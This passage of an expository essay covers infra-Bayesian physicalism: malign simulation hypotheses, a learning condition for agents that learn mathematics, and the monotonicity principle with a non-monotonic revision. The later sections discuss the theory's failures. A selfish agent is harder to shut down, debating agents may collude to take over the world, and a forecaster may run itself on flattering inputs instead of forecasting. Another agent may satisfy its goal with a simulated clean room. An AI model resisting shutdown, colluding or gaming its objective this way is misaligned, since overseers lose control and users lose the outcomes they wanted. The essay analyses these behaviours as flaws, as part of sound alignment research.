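A physicalist agent needs no bridge rule under either explanation, so the simulation hypothesis loses its 100-bit advantage. It still gets more weight if the simulators' laws are simpler than ours. The fair counterfactual disregards copies started with false memories, so it doesn't help against simulators who run $G$ from its first step. Kosoy and Appel claim only that the malign hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

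They hope this would be enough for what they call "consensus" algorithms. For example, an agent might take an action only if it is acceptable under every hypothesis with at least a millionth of the leading hypothesis's weight. If the true hypothesis has a thousandth of the simulators' weight, it can veto the replacement. At $2^{-100}$ of their weight, it falls below the threshold, and lowering the threshold enough to include it would also give a veto to a huge number of absurd hypotheses.

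### Whether AIXI already contains physicalism

The strongest defence of AIXI is that its prior is universal. For any computable way of assigning probabilities to percepts, Solomonoff's prior gives each sequence at least as much probability, up to a constant factor. Kosoy and Appel accept that one can rewrite a selfish physicalist agent as a Cartesian agent with a peculiar prior. AIXI's prior should then include the physicalist one, and AIXI should eventually learn to reason like a physicalist.

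Kosoy and Appel answer that the constant is too large. The peculiar prior has to refer to runs of the agent's program, so its description includes the agent's source code. If the prior covers worlds with several copies of the agent, its description also includes the loss function. AIXI can't include this prior because it is uncomputable and has no finite source code. A computable agent can include it, but a highly intelligent one requires long code and so gives physicalism very little initial weight.

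How much this matters depends on what the agent has to do. Suppose its code is a million bits long. Physicalism then starts with a factor of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. For pure prediction, this means at most a million bits of extra log loss over the agent's whole life, which is less data than an uncompressed photograph contains. The factor matters more for an agent that acts, because a single mistake can be irreversible. Kosoy and Appel also note that once an agent has narrowed its beliefs to a few fairly accurate hypotheses, the evidence that separates them may arrive slowly. For example, a simulators' hypothesis could agree with the true one on every observation before the one that matters.

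The same argument works in reverse, which is why an intelligent physicalist initially gives so little weight to the hypothesis that it stands outside the world. Kosoy and Appel suggest removing both penalties by measuring the length of every hypothesis relative to the agent's own code, so that referring to the code adds almost no length. For selfish agents, the two kinds of prior would then be roughly equivalent, and ordinary Cartesian algorithms might reason like physicalists.

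Some Cartesian agents might form physicalist hypotheses without being designed to. Kosoy told Filan that if AIXI had access to a computer with a halting oracle, a short program on that computer could implement AIXI, and AIXI could use the program to state physicalist hypotheses. (This works for the version of AIXI that tolerates small errors, since the exact version is harder to compute.) She still sees some advantage in building an agent as a physicalist from the start, and thinks that even without one, the theory would be needed to predict what such a Cartesian agent would come to believe. An intelligent agent with a computationally bounded prior needn't have long code, but Kosoy and Appel suspect that the number of states needed to translate a physicalist hypothesis into a Cartesian one would impose a similar penalty.

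All of this assumes that an agent can refer to its own code. A computer program can do so by quining, but people don't know their own source code and may not have any. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about one's own code as a topic for future work. Kosoy later concluded that the theory may not need to handle this uncertainty, because a person following the theory can carry out a procedure that quines the procedure's code instead of the person's. In effect, the person runs a physicalist agent in their head, with their own prior and values. This makes the theory usable in principle, but the agent then looks for runs of the procedure, not of the person. The worlds that contain the procedure needn't be the ones that best explain why the person exists.

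### Learning mathematics instead of physics

Kosoy and Appel expected physicalist agents to learn faster because they don't have to learn bridge rules, but their 2021 work contains no regret bounds to confirm this. About a year later, Kosoy reported that she had mostly worked on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits, which are Cartesian problems, and had made little progress on the open problems of physicalism.

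She has since turned to agents that learn about mathematics, because traps can prevent an agent from learning about physics. With ample computing power, such an agent can learn the results of computations by running them. It has a fixed prior about how the physical world depends on mathematics, and it consists of three modules:

- The *Simulator* is a general-purpose computer for thought experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans.
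- The *Learner* chooses which computations the Simulator runs, sees the results, and finally writes a program.
- The *Controller* runs that program, receiving observations from the outside world and sending actions to it.

The Learner and the Simulator work together in a training phase, without any outside observations. The Controller takes over in the deployment phase. Kosoy's condition for successful learning compares the Learner's rule $\mu^*$ with the best alternative for each length of training $\tau$:

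$$\sum_{\tau<N} \mathbb{E}_{\xi*\Theta}\big[l(\tau)\,\big\|\,\mu^*\tau\big] \;\le\; \sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi*\Theta}\big[l(\tau)\,\chi_{C^{\tau}_{\mu^*\pi}}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi*\Theta}\big[\chi_{E^{\tau}_{\mu^*}}\big]\,\epsilon(\Theta,N)\Big)$$

Here $\Theta$ is a hypothesis about mathematics, $\xi$ is the prior about the physical world, and $l(\tau)$ is the loss for training of length $\tau$. The left side adds up the expected losses when the Learner follows $\mu^*$. The first term on the right is the loss if it follows $\mu^*$ for all shorter lengths of training and the best policy $\pi$ for this one, where $C$ is the computational universes in which it does so. The last term is an allowance for imperfect learning. In it, $\epsilon$ must shrink to zero as $N$ grows, and the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is the expectation of the event $E$ that the world contains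 a copy of the agent that has followed $\mu^*$ so far. This factor makes the allowance smaller for an agent that is unlikely to exist, so a low probability of existing doesn't excuse poor learning.

For example, suppose a robot has to choose between two ropes, and its beliefs about physics imply that the right choice depends on a calculation that takes 50 steps. With less training than that, it has to guess, and a wrong guess means a loss of 1. With more, it knows the answer. Averaged over training lengths up to 1,000, its excess loss is at most 50/1,000 = 0.05, and over lengths up to 100,000, at most 0.0005. The robot never has to test a rope by hanging from it. But if its beliefs about rope are wrong, it will calculate a wrong answer and be confident in it, and nothing in the condition corrects this. Kosoy claims that an agent that learns the mathematics will come close to planning as well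 as its prior about the physical world allows.

The Learner may need to choose its computations at random. If it checks a fixed 100 cases out of a million, then in the worst case its beliefs allow, a pattern could hold in those 100 cases and fail in all the others. Kosoy also doesn't require the agent to learn about computations that never stop, since no experiment of any length would settle them.

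The condition ignores physical side effects, such as the heat from a long computation. It also ignores the value of the computations themselves, which matters if the Simulator simulates a person who suffers. Kosoy accepts this because an agent that had to worry about the effects of each experiment couldn't experiment freely. She thinks harmful processes inside the Simulator are unlikely to learn how to attack other computers, because no outside observations reach them. Once the Controller is running, the agent does take the effects of its program into account. The condition also applies only to copies of the Learner that are connected to a working Simulator and Controller, so the agent has to trust its own hardware. This creates a boundary between the Learner and the machine it runs on, similar to the one between agent and world that physicalism removed.

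The proposal uses a revised form of physicalist hypothesis that no longer requires the monotonicity principle. Kosoy has observed that, even with this revision, an agent can learn that the world is running a program but still can't confidently learn that it isn't. The proposal calls the theory infra-Bayesian physicalism, but Kosoy has since renamed it "formal computational realism", which she considers closer to the terminology of academic philosophy. She adds that one can even see the theory as a rejection of physicalism, because it holds that a physical theory is meaningless without beliefs about computable mathematics. She presents the learning condition as a candidate requirement for ideal agents, but she doesn't prove that any algorithm satisfies it, and the exact form of $\epsilon$ is still open.

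## What a physicalist agent can value

Kosoy's learning condition and the calculation of a policy's loss both take the loss function $L$ as given. Because $L$ depends only on computations, the theory solves an old problem about values. However, the 2021 version also rules out some ordinary preferences.

### Paperclips and quantum fields

Suppose someone builds an agent to make paperclips, and the agent learns that the world consists of quantum fields. Its values refer to paperclips, but paperclips don't appear in its best theory of the world. This mismatch is called an ontological crisis. A physicalist agent would face it all the time, because each of its hypotheses may have its own set $\Phi$ of physical states.

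One repair adds to each hypothesis a map from its physical states to a fixed list of states that the agent's values are defined over, such as the number of paperclips. Orseau and Ring's utility function, which is computed from a chosen window of the world, needs something similar. Kosoy and Appel reject this repair because the map is another bridge rule, with paperclips in place of camera pixels. Once a hypothesis includes a definition of paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles when every paperclip is red. Simulators could also encode a picture of our paperclips in their own particles, so that their hypothesis needs only a short map.

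In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel attach value to realized computations. Every hypothesis refers to the same programs, so the loss function means the same thing under all of them. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist paperclip maximiser would choose a model of physics in which paperclips are definable, then want the world to run that model's computations for a universe with many paperclips. Someone who cares about other people could treat a whole society as one large computation and want the world to run a good one.

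The loss function also isn't defined in terms of the agent's sensors or limbs, so a person and a robot can have exactly the same one. This makes it easier to say what it would mean for an AI system to share its user's goals.

A physicalist agent has to treat a simulation of a thing as the thing itself. Filan asked about someone who wants chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy replied that a physicalist agent can't have this preference, because it can't tell a quantum world that simulates a classical one from a classical world that simulates a quantum one. She said that people may find this either objectionable or liberating. If an agent's job is to clean a room, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a clean room would count as success, and simulating the room might take less work than cleaning it.

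### The best life so far

A selfish agent starts with a Cartesian loss $L(d)$ for every complete lifetime $d$. To translate it, Kosoy and Appel collect the experienced histories, $X_{y\alpha}$. These are the real histories $h$ of the fair counterfactual, each followed by an action $a$ that $G$ takes on $h$ in every universe in $\alpha$. The physicalist loss is

$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha) := \min_{ha \in X_{y\alpha}} \;\max_{d \,:\, ha \sqsubseteq d} L(d),$$

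where $ha \sqsubseteq d$ means that the lifetime $d$ begins with $ha$. The maximum fills in any missing part of a life with the worst continuation, and the minimum then selects the best-off copy.

For example, say a full life lasts four days and the loss is the number of bad days. One copy lives for four days, two of them bad, so its loss is 2. Another has two good days and then stops. The formula counts its two missing days as bad, so its loss is also 2. If the second copy gets a third good day, its loss and the agent's both fall to 1. The first copy's bad days no longer affect the agent's loss, and neither would a third copy whose four days were all bad.

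A variant allows the loss to depend on things the agent doesn't observe directly, such as how dirty a room is. The designer supplies a program that computes the room's next state from its current state, the agent's action and any outside influence. The designer also supplies a rule that determines what the agent's camera shows in each state. A history counts only if the world has run both the agent's program on the camera images and the room's program on the states that produced those images. The agent therefore can't lower a loss based on the room's dirtiness just by covering the camera.

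### Gliders and diamonds

For an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life, the relevant computations are those that work out a cell's later state from an earlier pattern. To find out whether a 5-by-5 patch contains a glider after four steps, one needs a 13-by-13 patch at the start and the shrinking patches in between, 445 cell states in all. Kosoy and Appel therefore consider finite chunks $C$ of space and time that include everything their own cells depend on. A chunk with contents $h$ is admissible, written $(C, h) \in Z_\alpha$, if all the universes in $\alpha$ agree that the transition programs give those contents. The loss has the same form as before:

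$$L_{\text{c-phys}}(y,\alpha) := \min_{(C,h) \in Z_\alpha} \;\max_{g \,:\, g|_C = h} L(g).$$

Here $g$ is a complete history of the infinite grid, and $g|_C = h$ means that $g$ matches the chunk. The physical world only has to run the transition programs somewhere, perhaps on an ordinary computer, and needn't be a cellular automaton itself.

Suppose the loss is 100 minus the number of gliders that ever appear, with a minimum of 0. If the world simulates a patch with three gliders, the definition taken literally gives a loss of 0, not the 97 one would expect. The transition programs receive patterns but not positions, so an imagined grid with the same patch at 34 distant places is also admissible, and that grid has 102 gliders. An agent meant to fill the grid with gliders would therefore reach the minimum loss with one simulated patch. Requiring each chunk to be the past of a single cell would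 presumably fix this, because the world would then have to run a program for the whole region.

The diamond maximiser replaces the Game of Life with a theory of physics. Its designer might define diamond by its chemical properties in classical physics or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. The two definitions may agree in our universe but disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. If the theory is incomplete, the agent has Knightian uncertainty about what the theory leaves open. Kosoy and Appel think human values have much the same form, but use a theory of people, implicit in our brains, instead of a theory of carbon.

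They don't know how to handle a theory that involves chance. For example, suppose carbon turns into diamond with probability 0.001, and the world runs a program that prints this probability. The program's output doesn't settle whether a diamond formed. If both histories count as realized, the minimum is reached in the one with the diamond, and the agent is as satisfied as if it had made a diamond.

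### Why fewer computations can never be better

All these loss functions have one property in common: running more computations never makes the loss larger. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, and it follows from the downward closure of the bridge transform. Let $(y, \alpha')$ be below $(y, \alpha)$ when $\alpha'$ is a subset of $\alpha$, so that the physical world settles at least as much about computations. For any function $f$, define

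$$f^{\max}(x) := \max_{x' \le x} f(x').$$

Proposition 3.1 states that $\Theta(f) = \Theta(f^{\max})$ for every downward-closed $\Theta$. Since $f^{\max}$ is never smaller than $f$, $\Theta(f) \leq \Theta(f^{\max})$. For the reverse inequality, we can take any contribution in $\Theta$ and move the weight at each point to the point at or below it where $f$ is highest. The new contribution is still in $\Theta$ because $\Theta$ is downward-closed, and $f$ has the same expectation under it as $f^{\max}$ had under the original. An agent whose loss function $L$ breaks the principle therefore gets the same worst-case losses as one with $L^{\max}$, which obeys it.

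Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Write $\alpha_\varnothing$, $\alpha_R$, $\alpha_G$ and $\alpha_{RG}$ for worlds in which it experiences neither room, only the red one, only the green one, or both. Monotonicity requires

$$L(\alpha_\varnothing) \ge L(\alpha_R) \ge L(\alpha_{RG}), \qquad L(\alpha_\varnothing) \ge L(\alpha_G) \ge L(\alpha_{RG}).$$

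The agent must rank experiencing neither room lowest and experiencing both highest, though ties are possible. It may rank the red and green rooms in either order.

Now suppose the designer wants the agent to hate the red room and like the green one:

| Rooms experienced | Intended loss $L$ | Effective loss $L^{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 5 | 8 |
| red only | 8 | 8 |
| green only | 2 | 5 |
| both | 5 | 5 |

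The agent still prefers the green room to the red one if it can have only one. But it no longer prefers having neither room to having the red one, and if it already has the green room, it would give up nothing to avoid also having the red one. This is because it always plans for the worst case, and whatever it does, it can't rule out that the world also runs it in a red room.

### Death, extra worlds and debates

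For a selfish agent, death can never be better than staying alive, however unpleasant life becomes. This makes the agent harder to shut down. Creating another copy of the agent can never be bad on balance, even if the copy suffers. For an agent that cares about more than itself, the destruction of everything that matters is always the worst outcome. A new world with no connection to this one can't make things worse, so no world is so bad that it would be better if it didn't exist.

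Two agents also can't have exactly opposite goals, because if $L$ and $-L$ both obey the principle, then $L$ doesn't depend on which computations the world runs. Kosoy applies this to debate, a proposal for training AI systems in which two of them argue and one wins what the other loses. She expects physicalist debaters to cooperate in taking over the world, after which they could run both their programs on the input "I won the debate". A forecaster would do better by running itself on inputs that show it making perfect forecasts than by forecasting. Discounting the future also has no direct meaning for these agents, since a program that runs late counts as much as one that runs early.

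People often have preferences that the monotonicity principle forbids. A dying patient may decline a treatment that would add a month of life in severe pain. Most people would refuse to create a world whose inhabitants did nothing but suffer, even if that world had no effect on anyone else. A monotone agent can be indifferent to creating such a world, but it can't prefer not to create it.

### Four responses

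Kosoy and Appel offer four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. They think the most likely is that the principle is right for perfect physicalists, and people aren't perfect physicalists. Nothing in our evolutionary past required us to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as a special part of nature. A theory of human preferences might then need extra beliefs about, for example, which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. This may well be true, but it leaves the theory without an account of the values an AI system would have to learn from people.

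They also consider that the formalism may be wrong. The 2025 revision starts from a repair they rejected in 2021, which was to keep only the largest sets $\alpha$.

Another possibility is that an agent can never be certain that death is the end. Suppose death without an afterlife has the worst possible loss, 10, a painful life has a loss of 9, and the agent gives probability 0.2 to an afterlife with a loss of 2. Death then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4, so the agent prefers it to the painful life. This reproduces the patient's choice but seems to give the wrong reason for it, since people who are sure that death is final also decline painful treatment.

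The last option is to accept the consequences, as a reader commenting on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* tentatively argued. Evolution had to give our ancestors a very strong aversion to severe harm, and it did so with crude signals. A preference for not existing could be a side effect of those signals, and it might not survive reflection. But that would explain where the preference comes from without showing that it is a mistake. The argument also has little bearing on the refusal to create other beings who suffer.

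In a review of the work about a year later, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism. She wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

### Whether the mismatch would matter

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel argue that if an AI system learned its user's loss function and then converted it into monotone form, the result would probably be close to what the user wants. They see two kinds of exception. The system might choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but they reply that if those are the only options, something has already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, and count only the best, though they think it would usually have no reason to do so.

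The first exception also affects choices about risk, even when the choice is not between two certain disasters. Suppose the user assigns a loss of 0 to a good future, 100 to the destruction of everything and 1,000 to a future of endless atrocities. Plan A has a 1 per cent chance of leading to atrocities, and plan B has a 5 per cent chance of leading to destruction. Otherwise both lead to a good future. The user's expected loss is 10 for A and 5 for B, so the user prefers B. The AI system cannot rank anything as worse than destruction, so it assigns destruction a loss of 1,000 too. Its expected loss is 10 for A and 50 for B, so it chooses A.

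Kosoy and Appel themselves raise one case of the second exception. An AI system working for both Alice and Bob might build each of them a separate world, and Alice's could contain copies of Bob to whom terrible things happen. The system would ignore this as long as Bob's own world was good. Bad worlds could also arise as by-products, for example if the system planned by simulating people in great detail. It would be indifferent to whether those simulations existed.

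Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that they may have overlooked other failures. They also suggested in 2021 that the problems might be milder in schemes that train an AI to imitate people. But in a later analysis, Kosoy expects a physicalist imitator to have the same incentive as the forecaster. She concluded that physicalism does more harm than good in most schemes for making AI safe. Her own alignment proposal, PreDCA, is an exception and depends critically on the formalism.

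### A belief that can rule computations out

In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Marcus Ogren works out a version of the theory without the constraint and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. It begins with beliefs that don't mention physical states at all. A *computationalist hypothesis* $\Theta$ is a set of contributions on $\Gamma \times 2^\Gamma$ that is closed, convex and downward closed in the usual sense of containing every smaller contribution. It also meets two conditions:

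$$\operatorname{supp}\Theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma, \qquad\quad \chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\,(s \times \mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma})_*\,\Theta \subseteq \Theta \;\text{ for every } s : \Gamma \to \Gamma.$$

The first requires the true universe $y$ to be in $\alpha$. The second is the swapping test from the bridge transform, applied directly to the belief. If $\Gamma$ is {1, 2, 3} and the belief allows universe 1 with $\alpha$ = {1, 2, 3}, it must also allow universes 2 and 3 with the same $\alpha$. Alternatively, it may allow only the pair of universe 1 and $\alpha$ = {1}. An agent therefore can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless it also believes that something in the world determines the answer.

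The original bridge transform produces beliefs of this kind, but only ones that always leave open the possibility that every program is running. Ogren's conservative transform, $\mathrm{CBr}$, can avoid this. For a physicalist hypothesis $\Xi$, let $\Omega_{\max}$ be the members of $\mathrm{Br}(\Xi)$ that are as high as possible in the information order, in which moving weight to a larger set $\alpha$ makes a contribution higher. The construction then has three steps:

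1. Apply every swap $s$ to every member of $\Omega_{\max}$, and discard any weight that lands outside its $\alpha$. Without this step, the result might fail the swapping test.
2. Add all averages and limits of the results.
3. Add every contribution that is nowhere larger than one of these.

This construction differs from the original transform mainly in starting only from $\Omega_{\max}$. Its later steps can remove weight from a contribution but never move that weight to a smaller $\alpha$. The proof of Proposition 3.1 depends on such a move, so it no longer applies, and the loss function can be anything.

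The box with the red and green light shows the effect on values. Suppose its program simulates an experience of pain, with a loss of 10 if the program is realized and 0 if it isn't. Unplugged, the box shows colours that don't depend on the program:

| Belief about the box | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| plugged in | 10 | 5 |
| unplugged | 10 | 0 |

The agent sees no point in unplugging the box with the original transform, but unplugs it with the conservative one. The designer's intended losses for the red and green rooms also work as written with the conservative transform. A selfish agent no longer has to judge the world by the best-off copy of itself, and could care about its average or worst-off copy instead.

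### What the revision keeps and what it costs

Applying the conservative transform a second time still changes nothing, and the transform can produce any computationalist hypothesis. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also proves that intersections, convex hulls and finite mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist hypotheses. An agent needs the mixture result because its prior is a mixture. Ogren calls these properties unsurprising and considers them weak evidence that the definition is natural.

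The main property that the revised theory gives up is refinement. In the 2021 theory, a more detailed description could only lower the loss, but in the revised theory it can also raise it. For example, the box with the faulty display always runs the painful program, but the display hides this. If the agent knows only about the light, it expects a loss of 5 from the program. If its description includes the memory chip that stores the output, it expects a loss of 10. This is closer to how people find out about suffering, but it means the agent's worst case no longer covers what a better description might reveal.

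An agent that dislikes certain computations also has a reason to avoid running them in its own reasoning. It can use rough rules to predict that a person would hate some experience, instead of simulating the person in detail. Ogren counts this as an advantage but warns that too much fear of harmful simulations could stop the agent from learning. The suggested remedy is to let the agent ignore such harms on a single trusted computer, so it may need some of the 2021 agent's indifference.

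The revision is not yet as developed as the older theory. Several proofs in the work on quantum mechanics rely on monotonicity, so the revision would need new ones. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap, since no one has shown that a physicalist agent can achieve low regret.

The bridge transform may not have been the only source of the trouble. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism itself under some reasonable extra assumptions, with or without physicalism, and that this is a significant flaw in the theory. The principle would follow, for example, if evidence could show that something exists but never that it doesn't. An agent that plans for the worst would then always assume that the suffering it fears is happening somewhere, and nothing it did could improve the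 worst case.

The revised theory weakens this argument without answering it. Suppose an agent gives weight 1/2 to a hypothesis in which only the box could run the painful program, and 1/2 to one in which a hidden machine might also be running it. Unplugging the box reduces the expected loss from 10 to 5, so the agent unplugs it. But whatever the agent observes under the first hypothesis is also compatible with the second, so it can't learn from experience that the hidden machine doesn't exist. How much it cares about unplugging the box depends on its initial weights.
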